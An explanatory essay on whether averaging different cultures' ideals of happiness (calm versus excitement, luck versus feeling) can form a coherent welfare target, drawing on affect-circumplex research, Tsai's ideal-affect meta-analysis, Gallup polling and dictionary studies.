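# Averaging Different Cultures' Conceptions of Happiness into One Welfare Target

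## What is being averaged, and what would make the result coherent

A welfare target is the state of people's lives that a policy, an index or an AI system is meant to bring about. Such targets often include happiness, but people in different cultures mean different things by the word. One natural remedy is to ask many people what a happy life is and average their answers. Whether that average makes sense as a target depends on what is averaged and how.

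Suppose a designer is building an assistant program that will suggest how users in several countries might spend their free time. The designer has to write down a single answer to "what does a happy life feel like?" as the program's target. The users disagree in at least three ways. Some would most like to feel enthusiastic and elated, others peaceful and serene, a difference psychologists have studied across cultures. Other users think of happiness as good fortune rather than a feeling (call these luck-based and feeling-based happiness). Oishi (2018), in *Culture and Subjective Well-Being*, traces the luck-based sense to the Greek *eudaimon*, which joins "good" to "guiding spirit", and dictionaries in many countries still record it. Users who agree on the feeling may still disagree on the amount, since surveys of ideal life satisfaction show that some people want as much happiness as they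 can get while others think a moderate level is ideal.

### The affect circle

Researchers often use the affect circle, or affective circumplex, to show how similar feelings are to one another, for example, that elation is closer to enthusiasm than to serenity. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) lays the circle out like a compass, with pleasure to the east, displeasure to the west, arousal (how stirred up or energised a person feels) to the north and sleepiness to the south. Russell gave each feeling an angle, measured anticlockwise from east: pleasure is at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant and sit on either side of pleasure, excitement with more arousal and relaxation with less.

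Russell tested the layout on 36 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. They sorted 28 feeling words into eight categories, then arranged the eight category names around a circle so that opposite feelings faced each other and similar ones were side by side. Ten students produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was .80. Russell used the sorting to compute an angle for each word, placing "happy" at 7.8°, "delighted" at 24.9° and "excited" at 48.6°.

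These tasks are good evidence of how students at one Canadian university organised English words, but weaker evidence for a scale that has to hold everywhere. *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* (2023) reports that valence, or pleasantness, accounted for 5% of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43% in Beijing. The two dimensions were therefore nearly independent in Finland but much more closely related in Beijing.

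Three regions of the circle matter most here. Excited states are pleasant and high in arousal, calm states are pleasant and low in arousal, and plain positive states lie between them. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" for excited states, "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" for calm states, and "happy", "content" and "satisfied" for plain positive states. The borders are partly a matter of choice. Russell called the category at 315°, the calm region, "contentment", whereas Tsai and colleagues count "content" as plain positive. An average of answers about calm therefore depends on which words the researcher counted as calm.

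### Actual and ideal affect

Actual affect is the set of feelings a person has, and ideal affect is the set they would ideally like to have. Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2015) express the difference as two questions people can ask themselves: "How am I feeling?" and "Is this a good feeling?"

The standard questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, uses one list of words to measure both actual and ideal feelings. Participants rate how much they actually feel each state, on average or over a typical week, and how much they would ideally like to feel it. Both ratings run from 1 (not at all or never) to 5 (all the time or an extreme amount). The designer's question concerns the ideal ratings, since the actual ratings would give only a baseline of how people already feel.

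Small changes of wording can change what people are rating. Tsai and colleagues contrast their question with that of Eid and Diener, who asked how appropriate or desirable different emotions were. A person might well think pride is inappropriate and still want to feel it. Using a list of feelings also decides one of the users' disagreements in advance, because nobody can rate good fortune on it. Someone with a luck-based view of happiness can fill in the form without reporting that view.

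### Effect size

Studies that compare groups often report the gap between them as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between the two group means, divided by the standard deviation of individuals within the groups (roughly, how far people typically are from their own group's mean):

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group's mean rating for ideal excitement is 3.5, another's is 3.1, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.8. Then *d* is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, about 69% of the first group are above the second group's mean, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. But about 31% of the second group want more excitement than the average member of the first.

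Because *d* has no units, it allows comparisons between studies that used different rating scales. But it depends on how alike the people in each sample are. The same gap of 0.4 gives a *d* of 1 if the standard deviation in each sample is only 0.4. This matters for research that relies on university students, who tend to resemble one another more than adults in general do. The designer can use *d* to measure how far apart two cultures' centres are relative to the disagreement within each culture, but *d* doesn't show whether a point between the centres would be a good target.

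### From answers to a goal

Any averaging of this kind has five steps: collecting answers, placing them on a common scale, weighting them, computing a centre, and treating that centre as a goal.

Collecting answers already involves selection. Tsai and colleagues pooled 124 datasets with 31,034 participants, a very large collection for this field. Just over 52% of the participants were in the United States, about 25% in East Asia, and 0.67% in Africa, all in Ghana. That mix suits the study's purpose of comparing particular cultural groups. But if the designer took the plain mean of the same data as humanity's ideal, Americans would get more than half the weight without anyone having chosen that weighting.

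Converting seven-point ratings to five-point ones is the easy part of placing answers on a common scale. The wording of a question may not translate. Oishi recounts how researchers working with Chinese, Vietnamese and Laotian refugees in Canada had to drop a questionnaire item about feeling "on top of the world" because they could not translate it. Members of some cultural groups also favour the middle of a rating scale, while others favour the ends. To control for this, Tsai and colleagues standardised each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation.

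The correction has a drawback that matters more when setting a target than when comparing groups. Imagine that two people rate the same four feelings, one giving 5, 5, 1, 1 and the other 4, 4, 2, 2. Standardising makes their answers identical. This removes noise if the second person merely dislikes the ends of rating scales, but if that person wants a more moderate emotional life, it removes what the designer wanted to know. Tsai and colleagues found a similar pattern of group differences with and without the correction, so their comparisons do not depend on it. But a designer who has to specify how much of a feeling to aim for still has to decide which explanation is right.

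Weighting and computing the centre are simple as arithmetic. With group means *m*₁ to *m*ₖ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ that add up to 1, the weighted mean is

*C* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ

With equal weights, the two invented means above average to 3.3. If the first group is four times as large and every person counts equally, the average is 3.42. The formula works for any weights, so the choice between these figures has to be justified on other grounds. The median, the answer with as many people above it as below, is another kind of centre and can differ from the mean when the answers are lopsided.

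The fifth step differs in kind from the other four because it turns the average into a goal. Until then, the average describes what people answered, and a description can be useful without being anyone's goal. *Ideal affect in daily life* (Tsai, 2017) recounts a study in which Tsai and her colleagues computed average ideal affect for college students in ten nations and compared the averages with how each nation's legislators smiled in their official photographs. Using the averages this way does not imply that any citizen of those nations ought to feel the national average.

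It may seem that ideal affect is a special case, because its subject matter is already a goal. Tsai (2013), in *Dynamics of ideal affect*, calls it exactly that, "a goal or desired state". But it is the goal of the person who answered. The average of many people's goals may not be a goal that any of them has, and a program that steers a user towards it needs some justification the user's own answer does not provide. *Happiness maximization is a WEIRD way of living* (2025) contains a related caution about taking one ideal of happiness, the greatest possible amount, and applying it across societies as policy. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

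One possible justification for averaging is that each person's answer is a guess, with its own random error, at a single correct answer to what a happy life feels like. Averaging would then cancel much of the error. This works only if a correct answer exists and the errors are largely independent. If a whole culture's answers lean the same way, collecting more of them will not cancel the lean, and the lean might not be an error at all.

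The average could also be justified as a compromise. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance from everyone's answers. So if the program harms people by steering them away from their ideals, and the harm grows with the square of the distance, aiming at the mean does the least total harm. This conclusion depends heavily on how harm grows. If harm is proportional to distance, the median does best. If harm levels off, so that being far from one's ideal is about as bad as being very far from it, the best point may lie inside one cluster of answers rather than between clusters. Either justification could be sound in a particular case, but someone has to argue for it, because an average can be calculated without one.

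### Three tests of coherence

One can ask whether an average is a coherent goal before asking whether it is the right one. Three tests distinguish the ways it could be incoherent.

An average passes the scale test if it is well defined on its scale. The answers have to measure the same thing, the distances between them have to be meaningful, and the result should not depend on an arbitrary convention. Averaging angles on the affect circle fails this test. Excitement is at 45° and relaxation at 315°, so the mean of the angles is 180°, which is displeasure, whereas averaging the two as points on the circle gives a point towards pleasure. The mean is 180° only because Russell labelled relaxation 315° instead of −45°, which would have served equally well. Researchers avoid this problem by averaging ratings for each kind of feeling separately. Averaging happiness as luck with happiness as feeling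 poses a more basic difficulty, since it is unclear whether there is any distance between them.

An average passes the holder test if someone holds it as an ideal. If half of a group rates its ideal excitement at 1 and the other half at 5, the mean is 3, a rating that nobody gave. An average is even more likely to fail when the target is a whole profile of feelings. The questionnaire covers eight kinds of feeling. Suppose that one person in five is close to the mean on each kind, and that the eight ratings are independent. Then only one person in 5⁸, or 390,625, is close to the mean on all eight. Real ratings are correlated, so the true share would differ, perhaps by a lot, but a profile can still be rare even when each of its ratings is common.

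An average passes the life test if its parts fit together in a life someone could lead. Ideals are tied to ways of living. On Tsai's account, people who want to influence their surroundings value excited states because influence takes action, and people who want to adjust to others value calm states because adjusting means holding back long enough to see what a situation requires. Averaging each feeling separately ignores these connections.

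An ideal can pass the holder test and fail the life test. For example, the questionnaire lets a participant give a 5 to both "excited" and "calm", but if 5 means all the time, nobody could feel both ways for a whole week. The reverse is also possible, since people might live contentedly in a way that none of them would have named as ideal.

A statistical artifact here is a figure that can be calculated correctly but describes neither anyone's ideal nor a coherent life. It passes the scale test but fails the holder test and the life test. An average that fails the scale test has a worse problem, because it has no correct calculation. One that fails only the holder test or only the life test is not an artifact, though it may still be a poor target. Being an artifact is no objection to a figure used only to describe or predict. The averages for the ten nations might all be artifacts and still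 help to predict how legislators smile.

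## The midpoint between calm and excitement

If one culture values excitement and another values calm, the obvious compromise is to aim halfway between them. The idea that cultures divide this way comes largely from Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), who compared the ideal affect of several cultural groups. They predicted that European Americans would want to feel excited more, and calm less, than East Asians do, because American culture emphasizes influencing one's surroundings while East Asian cultures emphasize adjusting to others.

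The results mostly matched expectations, according to a 2025 meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues. European Americans wanted more excitement and less calm than East Asian Americans in the first of two studies, and than Hong Kong Chinese in the second. The second study also included Chinese Americans, who wanted as much excitement as European Americans and more calm than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement and calm they actually felt, which suggested that culture shapes people's ideals more than their everyday feelings.

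Even so, the differences between East and West were a matter of degree, and most people in the two studies wanted a good deal of both excitement and calm. In the first study, European Americans wanted excitement more than calm, while East Asian Americans wanted the two about equally. In the second, European Americans wanted them about equally, and both Chinese groups preferred calm.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

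Tsai and colleagues later tested the same predictions on far more people. They asked researchers for individual participants' answers instead of combining published averages, because teams had used different lists of feelings and many had published only some of their results. They found 103 suitable reports, and researchers agreed to share data from 68 of them. After further appeals for unpublished work, they had 124 datasets from 70 published and 18 unpublished reports, covering the years 2002 to 2023. The unpublished data are valuable because journals tend to favour studies that find differences.

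Tsai and colleagues' main comparison covered 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians. They used standardised ratings, where 0 is a person's own average across all the listed feelings, and adjusted for how much people actually felt each one.

Ideal excitement averaged 0.68 for European Americans and 0.53 for East Asians (*d* = 0.32), as the theory predicted. Ideal calm was also higher for European Americans, averaging 0.98 compared with 0.92 for East Asians (*d* = 0.15), the reverse of the prediction. East Asian Americans, who may combine the two ideals, averaged 0.63 for excitement and 1.01 for calm.

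Both main groups wanted calm more than excitement, by 0.30 among European Americans and 0.39 among East Asians. These gaps are larger than the differences between the groups, which are 0.15 for excitement and 0.06 for calm. The midpoint between the two cultures' ideals therefore also leans towards calm. The largest difference Tsai and colleagues found between the groups was that East Asians were less averse to feeling dull, sleepy and sluggish (*d* = 0.51), although both groups gave these feelings low ratings.

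The result for excitement held in data from Tsai's team and from other teams, for students and for other adults, and in published and unpublished studies. The result for calm is less consistent. In datasets from Tsai's team, European Americans and East Asians did not differ in ideal calm, while in datasets from other teams European Americans wanted more. The *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* include two further versions of the comparison. Without the adjustment for actual feelings, the difference in ideal calm shrinks to *d* = 0.11 and is no longer statistically significant. On the raw ratings it grows to 0.30, again with European Americans higher. East Asians did not want more calm than European Americans in any of these analyses.

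European Americans' ideal calm rose by 0.009 points a year on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.017), which may partly explain the reversal. Over 20 years, that comes to 0.18 points, close to the 0.22 points that separate European Americans from East Asians on the raw ratings. Tsai and colleagues had predicted a rise, and they suggest financial crises, political polarisation, gun violence and social media as possible causes. They also found that European Americans reported feeling less calm and less excited over the same period.

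The evidence for this trend is fairly weak. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and the difference in trends among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .053). Different people took part in different years, so a change in who volunteered could look like a change in ideals. Ideal excitement did not change. But if the rise in ideal calm is real, a target based on the 2006 results would no longer reflect what European Americans want.

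### Whether the ratings are comparable

Averaging the groups' answers makes sense only if people from different cultures who want the same amount of a feeling give it the same rating. Tsai and colleagues checked this for 16 sets of ratings, covering the ideal and actual versions of eight kinds of feeling. The weaker test was whether each word tracks the underlying feeling equally closely in every group. On the raw ratings, 15 sets passed and one narrowly failed. The strictest test also requires people in different groups with the same underlying level of feeling to give each word the same rating, on average. Only 5 of the 16 sets passed this test, which researchers normally require before comparing group averages.

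Tsai and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in how people use rating scales, but standardising the ratings doesn't clearly fix the problem. In the *Supplemental Materials*, the standardised ratings of ideal excitement fail even the weaker test, because the fit of the statistical model worsens by .028 and the limit is .01.

The problem may be that the size of the cultural gap depends on which word is used to measure it. European Americans gave "excited" an average ideal rating of 3.68 and East Asians gave it 3.14, a gap of 0.54. The gap was 0.35 for "enthusiastic" and only 0.05 for "elated". A researcher who had measured ideal excitement with "elated" alone, using raw ratings, would have found almost no cultural difference. The standardised ratings of calm states show a similar pattern. European Americans scored higher on "calm" (0.88 against 0.75), but the groups were nearly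 level on "peaceful" and "relaxed".

East Asians may want less of the feeling that English speakers call excitement, or the translations of "excited" may be less attractive words. The ratings are consistent with both explanations. As a welfare target, the average therefore comes close to failing the scale test, because a change in wording can move the midpoint even when nobody intended to change the subject.

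### How large the difference is

Suppose for the moment that the ratings are comparable, that they follow a bell curve in each group, and that the two curves are equally wide. With *d* = 0.32 for ideal excitement, the midpoint is then 0.16 standard deviations from each group's average. The share of area that the two curves have in common is

overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2) = 2Φ(−0.16) ≈ 0.87

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. So the two distributions of ideal excitement overlap by about 87%. If one picked a European American and an East Asian at random, the European American would want more excitement about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

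The same effect size also shows how much of the disagreement is between cultures. Take two groups of equal size and set the variance within each at 1. The variance between them is the squared distance of each group's average from the midpoint, 0.16² = 0.0256. As a share of the total this is

0.0256 / (1 + 0.0256) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. The other 97.5% lies between people in the same group.

A designer worried about imposing one culture's ideal on another might give each culture its own target for excitement instead of averaging. If the harm from a poor fit grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal, separate targets would reduce the total harm by only about 2.5% compared with a single target at the midpoint. The reduction is small because the average person is about 0.8 standard deviations from their own group's mean, five times as far as that mean is from the midpoint.

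These figures are approximate. Measurement error adds to the spread within each group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. A standard correction, using a reliability of .70 for ideal excitement, raises *d* to about 0.38 and lowers the overlap to about 85%. The category "East Asians" also hides differences among East Asians, some of them larger than the difference between East Asians and European Americans. A small difference between averages can also become a large one at the extremes. With *d* = 0.32, European Americans would be about twice as common as East Asians among people whose ideal excitement is at least two standard deviations above the midpoint. This need not matter to a designer choosing a target for everyone, though it might to a company selling skydiving lessons.

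The midpoint is close to both cultures' averages, so it can hardly misrepresent one much more than the other. But "halfway between calm and excitement" could mean a single feeling that lies between them, a moderate amount of each, or a life that alternates between them. An assistant program aiming for the single feeling might suggest dinner with an old friend, while one aiming for alternation might suggest a concert on Friday and a Sunday with no plans.

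### A single feeling on the affect circle

On Russell's affect circle, excited states are at 45° and calm states at −45°. One can treat each as an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the first coordinate for pleasantness and the second for arousal:

excited = (cos 45°, sin 45°) = (0.71, 0.71)

calm = (cos 45°, −sin 45°) = (0.71, −0.71)

average = (0.71, 0)

Averaging calm and excitement cancels their opposite levels of arousal, so the midpoint is pleasant with neutral arousal. It lies 0.71 from the centre, while calm and excitement each lie at a distance of 1. If distance from the centre represents the strength of a feeling, the midpoint is a weaker feeling than either calm or excitement.

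This arrow points toward plain positive states. In every cultural group that Tsai and colleagues compared, participants wanted these states most, calm states next and excited states least. The averages for ideal affect, on the original scale of 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Group | Plain positive states | Calm states | Excited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4.37 | 4.04 | 3.65 |
| East Asian Americans | 4.42 | 4.11 | 3.61 |
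| East Asians | 4.07 | 3.84 | 3.37 |
| Whole pooled sample | 4.23 | 3.95 | 3.54 |

The order is the same on standardised ratings, with or without the adjustment for actual feelings, but the margin is small for some words. East Asians gave "peaceful" and "satisfied" the same average rating, 3.98.

Many people would choose the direction of the circle average, but taken literally, the arithmetic sets a target of mild happiness, about 70% as strong as the excitement or calm that people started with. The participants wanted plain positive states more than either. The average is weaker because its length is the cosine of the angle between each arrow and pleasure. It would be 0.87 if excited and calm states were at 30° and −30°, and 0.5 if they were at 60° and −60°.

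One can also set the arrows' lengths from the groups' own ratings, counting a rating of 1 ("not at all") as zero. The average for European Americans then points about 4° to the calm side of pleasure, and the average for East Asians about 5°. This treats the ratings as more exact than they are, but it shows how little the two cultures differ in direction when each person's wishes for both calm and excitement are counted.

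Judging by these ratings, plain positive states therefore pass the holder test about as well as any shared target could. But people may agree on little more than the word "happy". If they use it for whichever pleasant state they favour, an enthusiast and a quiet person will both give it a 5 and mean different things. "Satisfied" is also partly a judgement that things are going well, which can accompany almost any level of arousal. A program told to make its users happy would still have to find out whether they wanted excitement or calm.

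### Moderate amounts of both

Another way to find a midpoint, without using the circle, is to average the ratings for excited and calm states separately. Weighting European Americans and East Asians equally gives about 3.5 for excitement and 3.9 for calm. On this scale, 3 means "half the time" or "a moderate amount" and 4 means "most of the time", so both averages are above moderate, and the one for calm is close to "most of the time".

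People can want a lot of both excitement and calm because the two are not opposites. Across the pooled sample, the correlation between ideal excitement and ideal calm was .40, so people who wanted more of one tended to want more of the other. The *Supplemental Materials* report similar correlations within each group (.39 for European Americans, .33 for East Asian Americans and .35 for East Asians), so the positive correlation does not come only from mixing the groups.

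Excitement and calm are 90° apart on the circle, which implies that they are not opposites. The opposite of excitement is a low-arousal unpleasant state such as dullness, and the opposite of calm is a high-arousal unpleasant state such as nervousness. Consistent with this, ideal excitement correlated at −.29 with the ideal ratings for dull, sleepy and sluggish, and ideal calm correlated at −.38 with those for hostile, nervous and fearful.

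The way people use rating scales probably inflates the .40 somewhat. Someone who favours the ends of the scale will rate all pleasant feelings high and all unpleasant ones low, which produces this pattern. Standardising the ratings would remove this effect, but it can also distort correlations, so Tsai and colleagues used raw ratings here. Still, the effect would have to be very strong to hide a real opposition between the two ideals.

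A substantial minority of people seem to hold something close to the averaged ideal. In the pooled sample, the standard deviations were 0.80 for ideal excitement and 0.79 for ideal calm. If the ratings followed bell curves with a correlation of .40, about 24% of people would be within half a point of the average on both feelings, and the rest would be further off on at least one. This is only a rough estimate, because real ratings stop at 5.

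### Alternating between calm and excitement

People who want plenty of both calm and excitement might want them at different times. This is perhaps the most natural way to picture a life with a lot of each, and it avoids the weakened pleasure of the circle average because each feeling can be as strong as the person likes.

Someone who spends half the week fully excited and the other half fully calm has an average position of (0.71, 0) on the circle. Someone who feels mildly pleased all week, and never excited or especially calm, has a much duller week but the same average. An assistant program that scored its suggestions by the weekly average alone would treat the two weeks as equally good, although almost everyone would prefer one to the other.

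The questionnaire does not separate the two cases either, because its labels combine frequency and amount. A person who answers 3 for both "excited" and "calm" might want a moderate level of each most days, or strong excitement half the time and deep calm the other half. Tsai and colleagues also left out studies of what people wanted to feel at a particular moment, so the ratings don't show when or in what order people want these feelings.

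The pooled averages cast some doubt on strict alternation. If the five points on the scale stand for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, the averages correspond to being excited about 64% of the time and calm about 74%, which adds up to 138%. Either people want to feel excited and calm at once for a good part of the week, or they do not read the scale as measuring shares of time. The second explanation seems more likely, since the label for 5 can mean "an extreme amount" as well as "all the time". If so, a designer can learn very little from the averages about how to divide up a week, and a target that involves alternation needs other evidence, such as people's answers about when they want each feeling.

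### A calm life or an exciting life

In 2020 the polling company Gallup asked people in 116 countries and territories a more direct question: "Would you rather live an exciting life or a calm life?" Its partner was Wellbeing for Planet Earth, a Japanese foundation that wanted international surveys to include non-Western ideas about wellbeing. Crabtree and Lai's *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* reported that 72% chose a calm life and 16% an exciting one. The World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* gives slightly different totals for the same question: 74.3% for calm, 17.4% for exciting, 8% for both and 0.4% for neither. Neither publication explains the difference, but giving more weight to populous countries could produce one, since 24% of people in South Asia answered "both", far more than in any other region.

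More people chose a calm life than an exciting one in 114 of the 116 places, by at least 15 percentage points. The exceptions were Georgia, where more people chose an exciting life, and Vietnam, where neither choice was clearly ahead. In Kyrgyzstan, Israel and Cambodia, calm was the most common answer, but fewer than half of people chose it.

The midpoint may still be a reasonable target even though these results show that nearly three-quarters of the world prefers calm to excitement. A forced choice shows which of the two a person puts first, while a rating shows how much they want each. If most people rate calm only slightly higher, a large majority can still choose it in a poll.

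In the pooled ratings, ideal calm was 0.41 points above ideal excitement. With a correlation of .40, the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two ratings is about 0.87. If those differences are normally distributed, roughly 68% of people would rate calm above excitement, which is close to Gallup's 72%. The average participant still wanted to feel excited more than half the time, and a person who prefers calm may want nearly as much excitement.

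The form of the question also made it hard to answer "both". *Balance and harmony in the Gallup World Poll* (Lomas, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2022) shows the questionnaire with "both" and "neither" in brackets beside "don't know" and "refused", which usually means that interviewers accept those answers but do not read them out. If so, the 8% who said "both" gave an answer they had not been offered, and the share of people who would like both is probably a good deal higher.

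The poll fits the meta-analysis better than one might expect if it is read as a measure of relative preference. In the ratings, East Asians did not want more calm than European Americans, but they wanted less excitement, so they favoured calm over excitement by a wider margin. That margin shows up when people have to choose between the two. In the poll, 85% in East Asia preferred a calm life, compared with 75% in the United States and Canada, which seems to support the 2006 prediction about calm. An East–West division still describes the poll as a whole badly, since Latin America, at 82%, was almost level with East Asia, and Western Europe and Southeast Asia were both at 68%.

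The poll's timing is another concern. Interviewing began in March 2020, and Crabtree and Lai acknowledge that the pandemic may have made a calm life more appealing than usual. They hoped later rounds would show how much. But the 2021 questionnaire omitted the question about calm because, as Lomas and colleagues explain, it could not be adapted to a new format in which people said how often they felt something. The 2022 module was different again, with 12 items on balance and harmony that its designers intend to keep in future years. It does not provide the before-and-after comparison that Crabtree and Lai wanted.

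Researchers collected most of the ratings well before 2020, and the average participant answered around the end of 2014. Calm was already ahead of excitement in all three cultural groups. The pandemic may therefore have enlarged the majority for calm, but it probably did not create the preference, at least in the countries that both sources cover.

A deeper difference between the poll and the ratings is that Gallup asked about a life rather than a feeling. Lomas and colleagues had first tested the question "Would you rather feel contentment or excitement most days of your life?" on about ten people in each of seven countries. Translators struggled with "contentment", and in some languages "excitement" had a sexual meaning. Nearly half of the Tunisians could not answer, while all the Ethiopians chose excitement. Several people objected that the two words were hard to compare because they were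 not opposites, as the correlations also suggest. Gallup then proposed the version about an exciting or a calm life.

The new wording made the question easier to answer but changed what it measured. A calm life may mean a steady income, a safe street and no family emergencies, and someone who wants all of that can still want to feel elated at a football match. An exciting life can also contain a great deal of fear. The World Happiness Report acknowledges that the question is an imperfect measure of whether people prefer low-arousal or high-arousal feelings. It also reports that people in richer countries were more likely to choose an exciting life (a correlation of .37 with GDP per person), and suggests that they may have the security to pursue excitement. On that interpretation, many people who chose a calm life were choosing safety.

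In the same survey, people who preferred a calm life rated their own lives 0.09 points lower on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, after adjustment for income, health and many other factors. The difference is tiny and does not establish cause, but it gives no support to the idea that a preference for calm reveals what makes lives go well.

The poll gives the designer of the assistant program useful evidence about the circumstances most people would like to live in. It would be a good reason not to fill everyone's calendar with risks and surprises. It is much weaker evidence about how a free evening should feel, because someone with the calm life they asked for may want to spend that evening dancing.

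## Luck-based and feeling-based happiness

Calm and excitement are both feelings, so a person can want some of each, and a researcher can ask how much. Luck-based and feeling-based answers are harder to average because the designer's users disagree about whether happiness is a feeling at all. The average would have to fall halfway between being fortunate (having good health and a secure income, for example) and feeling content, and it is unclear what that could be.

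### Dictionaries of 30 nations

Much of the evidence that cultures divide this way comes from dictionaries. For *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (2013), Oishi, Graham and colleagues asked collaborators in 30 nations to choose the local words closest to "happiness", look them up in the most authoritative dictionary and translate the entries. Two assistants then scored each entry 3 if luck or good fortune was the first definition, 2 if it was the second, 1 if it came further down and 0 if it was absent.

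Luck appeared in the entries of 24 nations, but not in those of the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India or Kenya. Language alone does not explain the division, since Australia's entries included luck but the American ones did not, and Guatemala was the only one of the four Spanish-speaking nations whose entries included it. Luck is the main idea in some entries. The Norwegian entry for *lykke* lists destiny first, then luck and good living conditions, and a lasting feeling of enjoyment only fourth.

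The figure of 24 is less reliable than it looks. The assistants counted favourable life circumstances as luck, and the translated entries for China and Romania mention neither luck nor fortune. The average score was about 1.55 out of 3, so luck was often a secondary meaning. Some of the dictionaries are also questionable evidence of how people in those countries speak today. Pakistan's entry comes from a Punjabi dictionary of 1895, and Mozambique's from a dictionary published in Portugal. The collaborators for China and Singapore used dictionaries with the same title, but one translated the entry for *kuaile* as "excited" and "relaxing" and the other as "feeling fortunate or satisfied".

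Oishi and colleagues tested whether five national characteristics might explain the scores. They found no significant relationship with wealth, individualism, historical levels of disease or immigration. Nations further from the equator did have more luck-based definitions (*r* = .36), perhaps because people in harsh climates had less control over their lives. But this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = .049), and one such result in five tests could easily be chance.

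### American English since 1790

The American entry once included luck. In the 1850 edition of Webster's dictionary, the first definition of happiness concerned agreeable sensations and the second was "good luck; good fortune". Most editions from 1894 onwards put good fortune first, but the 1961 edition marked that sense as archaic.

The archaic sense still came first in 1961, so the editors cannot have listed the senses by how common they were. They may have listed them by age. If editors elsewhere did the same, a score of 3 in the 30-nation study could mean that luck is a word's oldest sense rather than its main one.

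To date the change more closely, Oishi and colleagues examined US State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2010. Two assistants rated how far each use of "happy" or "happiness" referred to good fortune. In 1812 James Madison spoke of "the happy condition of our country", meaning that food was easy to get and wages were high. In 2003 George W. Bush spoke of "seniors happy with the current Medicare system". The good-fortune sense became rarer over time (*r* = −.37), with a steep drop around 1920.

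Presidents also came to use the two words less often overall, from 2.25 times per address under George Washington to 0.38 under Bush, which could partly explain a fall in the number of uses meaning "fortunate". But Oishi and colleagues report that the basic finding held when they used average ratings instead of counts.

Oishi and colleagues also searched American books from 1800 to 2008 for the phrases "happy nation" and "happy person". Before 1920, "happy nation" appeared 2.8 times as often as "happy person", but after 1920, "happy person" appeared more than five times as often. This is weaker evidence, because "happy" can mean fortunate or in good spirits in either phrase. They acknowledge that the difference between nation and person is not the same as the difference between luck and feeling, but in the presidents' addresses the fortunate sense was often used for the nation and the feeling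 sense for individuals.

Their explanation is that growing wealth gave Americans a greater sense of control over their lives and made luck seem less important. The timing fits, but their measure of wealth correlated almost perfectly with the year (*r* = .99). The data therefore cannot distinguish the effect of wealth from that of anything else that changed steadily over the same two centuries.

The turning point around 1920 is when the luck sense faded. *A global history of happiness* (Lomas, Case and colleagues, 2021) dates the start of the feeling sense to about the 1590s, so English speakers seem to have used one word for both senses for over three centuries.

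### What people say when asked

Dictionaries record what a word can mean, not what its speakers value. A German who catches a train with seconds to spare may say *Glück gehabt* ("that was lucky") without implying anything about the best kind of life. The same person might want peace of mind most and call that *Glück* too. Dictionaries also don't show which sense people have in mind when a survey asks how happy they are.

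Some indirect evidence suggests that the luck sense affects survey answers. Across 29 nations in Gallup's 2008 polls, people reported less happiness where the dictionary definitions emphasised luck more (*r* = −.41). People in those nations may apply the word less readily. Oishi and colleagues cite the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's example that an English speaker can say "I'll be quite happy to do it", but a French speaker would not use *heureux* for anything so ordinary. If usage does differ in this way, an international average of reported happiness combines answers to somewhat different questions. But the nations also differ in many other ways that could produce the same correlation.

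For *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016) asked 2,799 city dwellers aged 30 to 60 in 12 countries, "What is happiness for you?" Five countries were in Europe (Norway, Hungary, Croatia, Portugal and Italy), four were in the Americas (the United States, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina), and the others were India, South Africa and New Zealand. People answered in their own words and in the local language. The researchers divided the answers into 7,551 definitions and sorted them by topic.

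Only 13 of the definitions (0.17%) mentioned luck or fortune, while 48 people replied that happiness does not exist. About 42% of the definitions described an inner state. Almost 30% of these, or roughly an eighth of all the definitions, concerned inner harmony, which covered inner peace, balance, contentment and a general well-being of mind and body. Harmony was the most common inner state in every country except Croatia, where satisfaction came first.

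The remaining 58% or so concerned circumstances, especially relationships. About 32% of participants mentioned family and 29% mentioned friends or other people. These shares varied widely by country. For example, 61% of Norwegians mentioned family, compared with 10% of Argentines. Participants also regularly mentioned health, work and standard of living.

The Norwegian dictionary entry for *lykke* puts destiny and luck first, but even if all 13 answers about luck had come from Norway, they would have come from at most 6% of the 216 Norwegian participants. Delle Fave and colleagues also consulted dictionaries for the 12 countries and found luck or fortune in most of them, although they disagree with Oishi and colleagues about Italy and Argentina. Whichever team is right about those two countries, a meaning can be prominent in a dictionary even when people rarely mention it in describing their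 own happiness.

The figure of 0.17% still understates luck-based happiness in the broader sense of favourable circumstances. Oishi and colleagues counted such circumstances as luck, while Delle Fave and colleagues put them into separate categories such as family and health. Someone who answers "my children are healthy" has named good fortune without calling it luck. But that person may be describing what makes them happy rather than what happiness is. Delle Fave and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the two, and participants could easily do so too.

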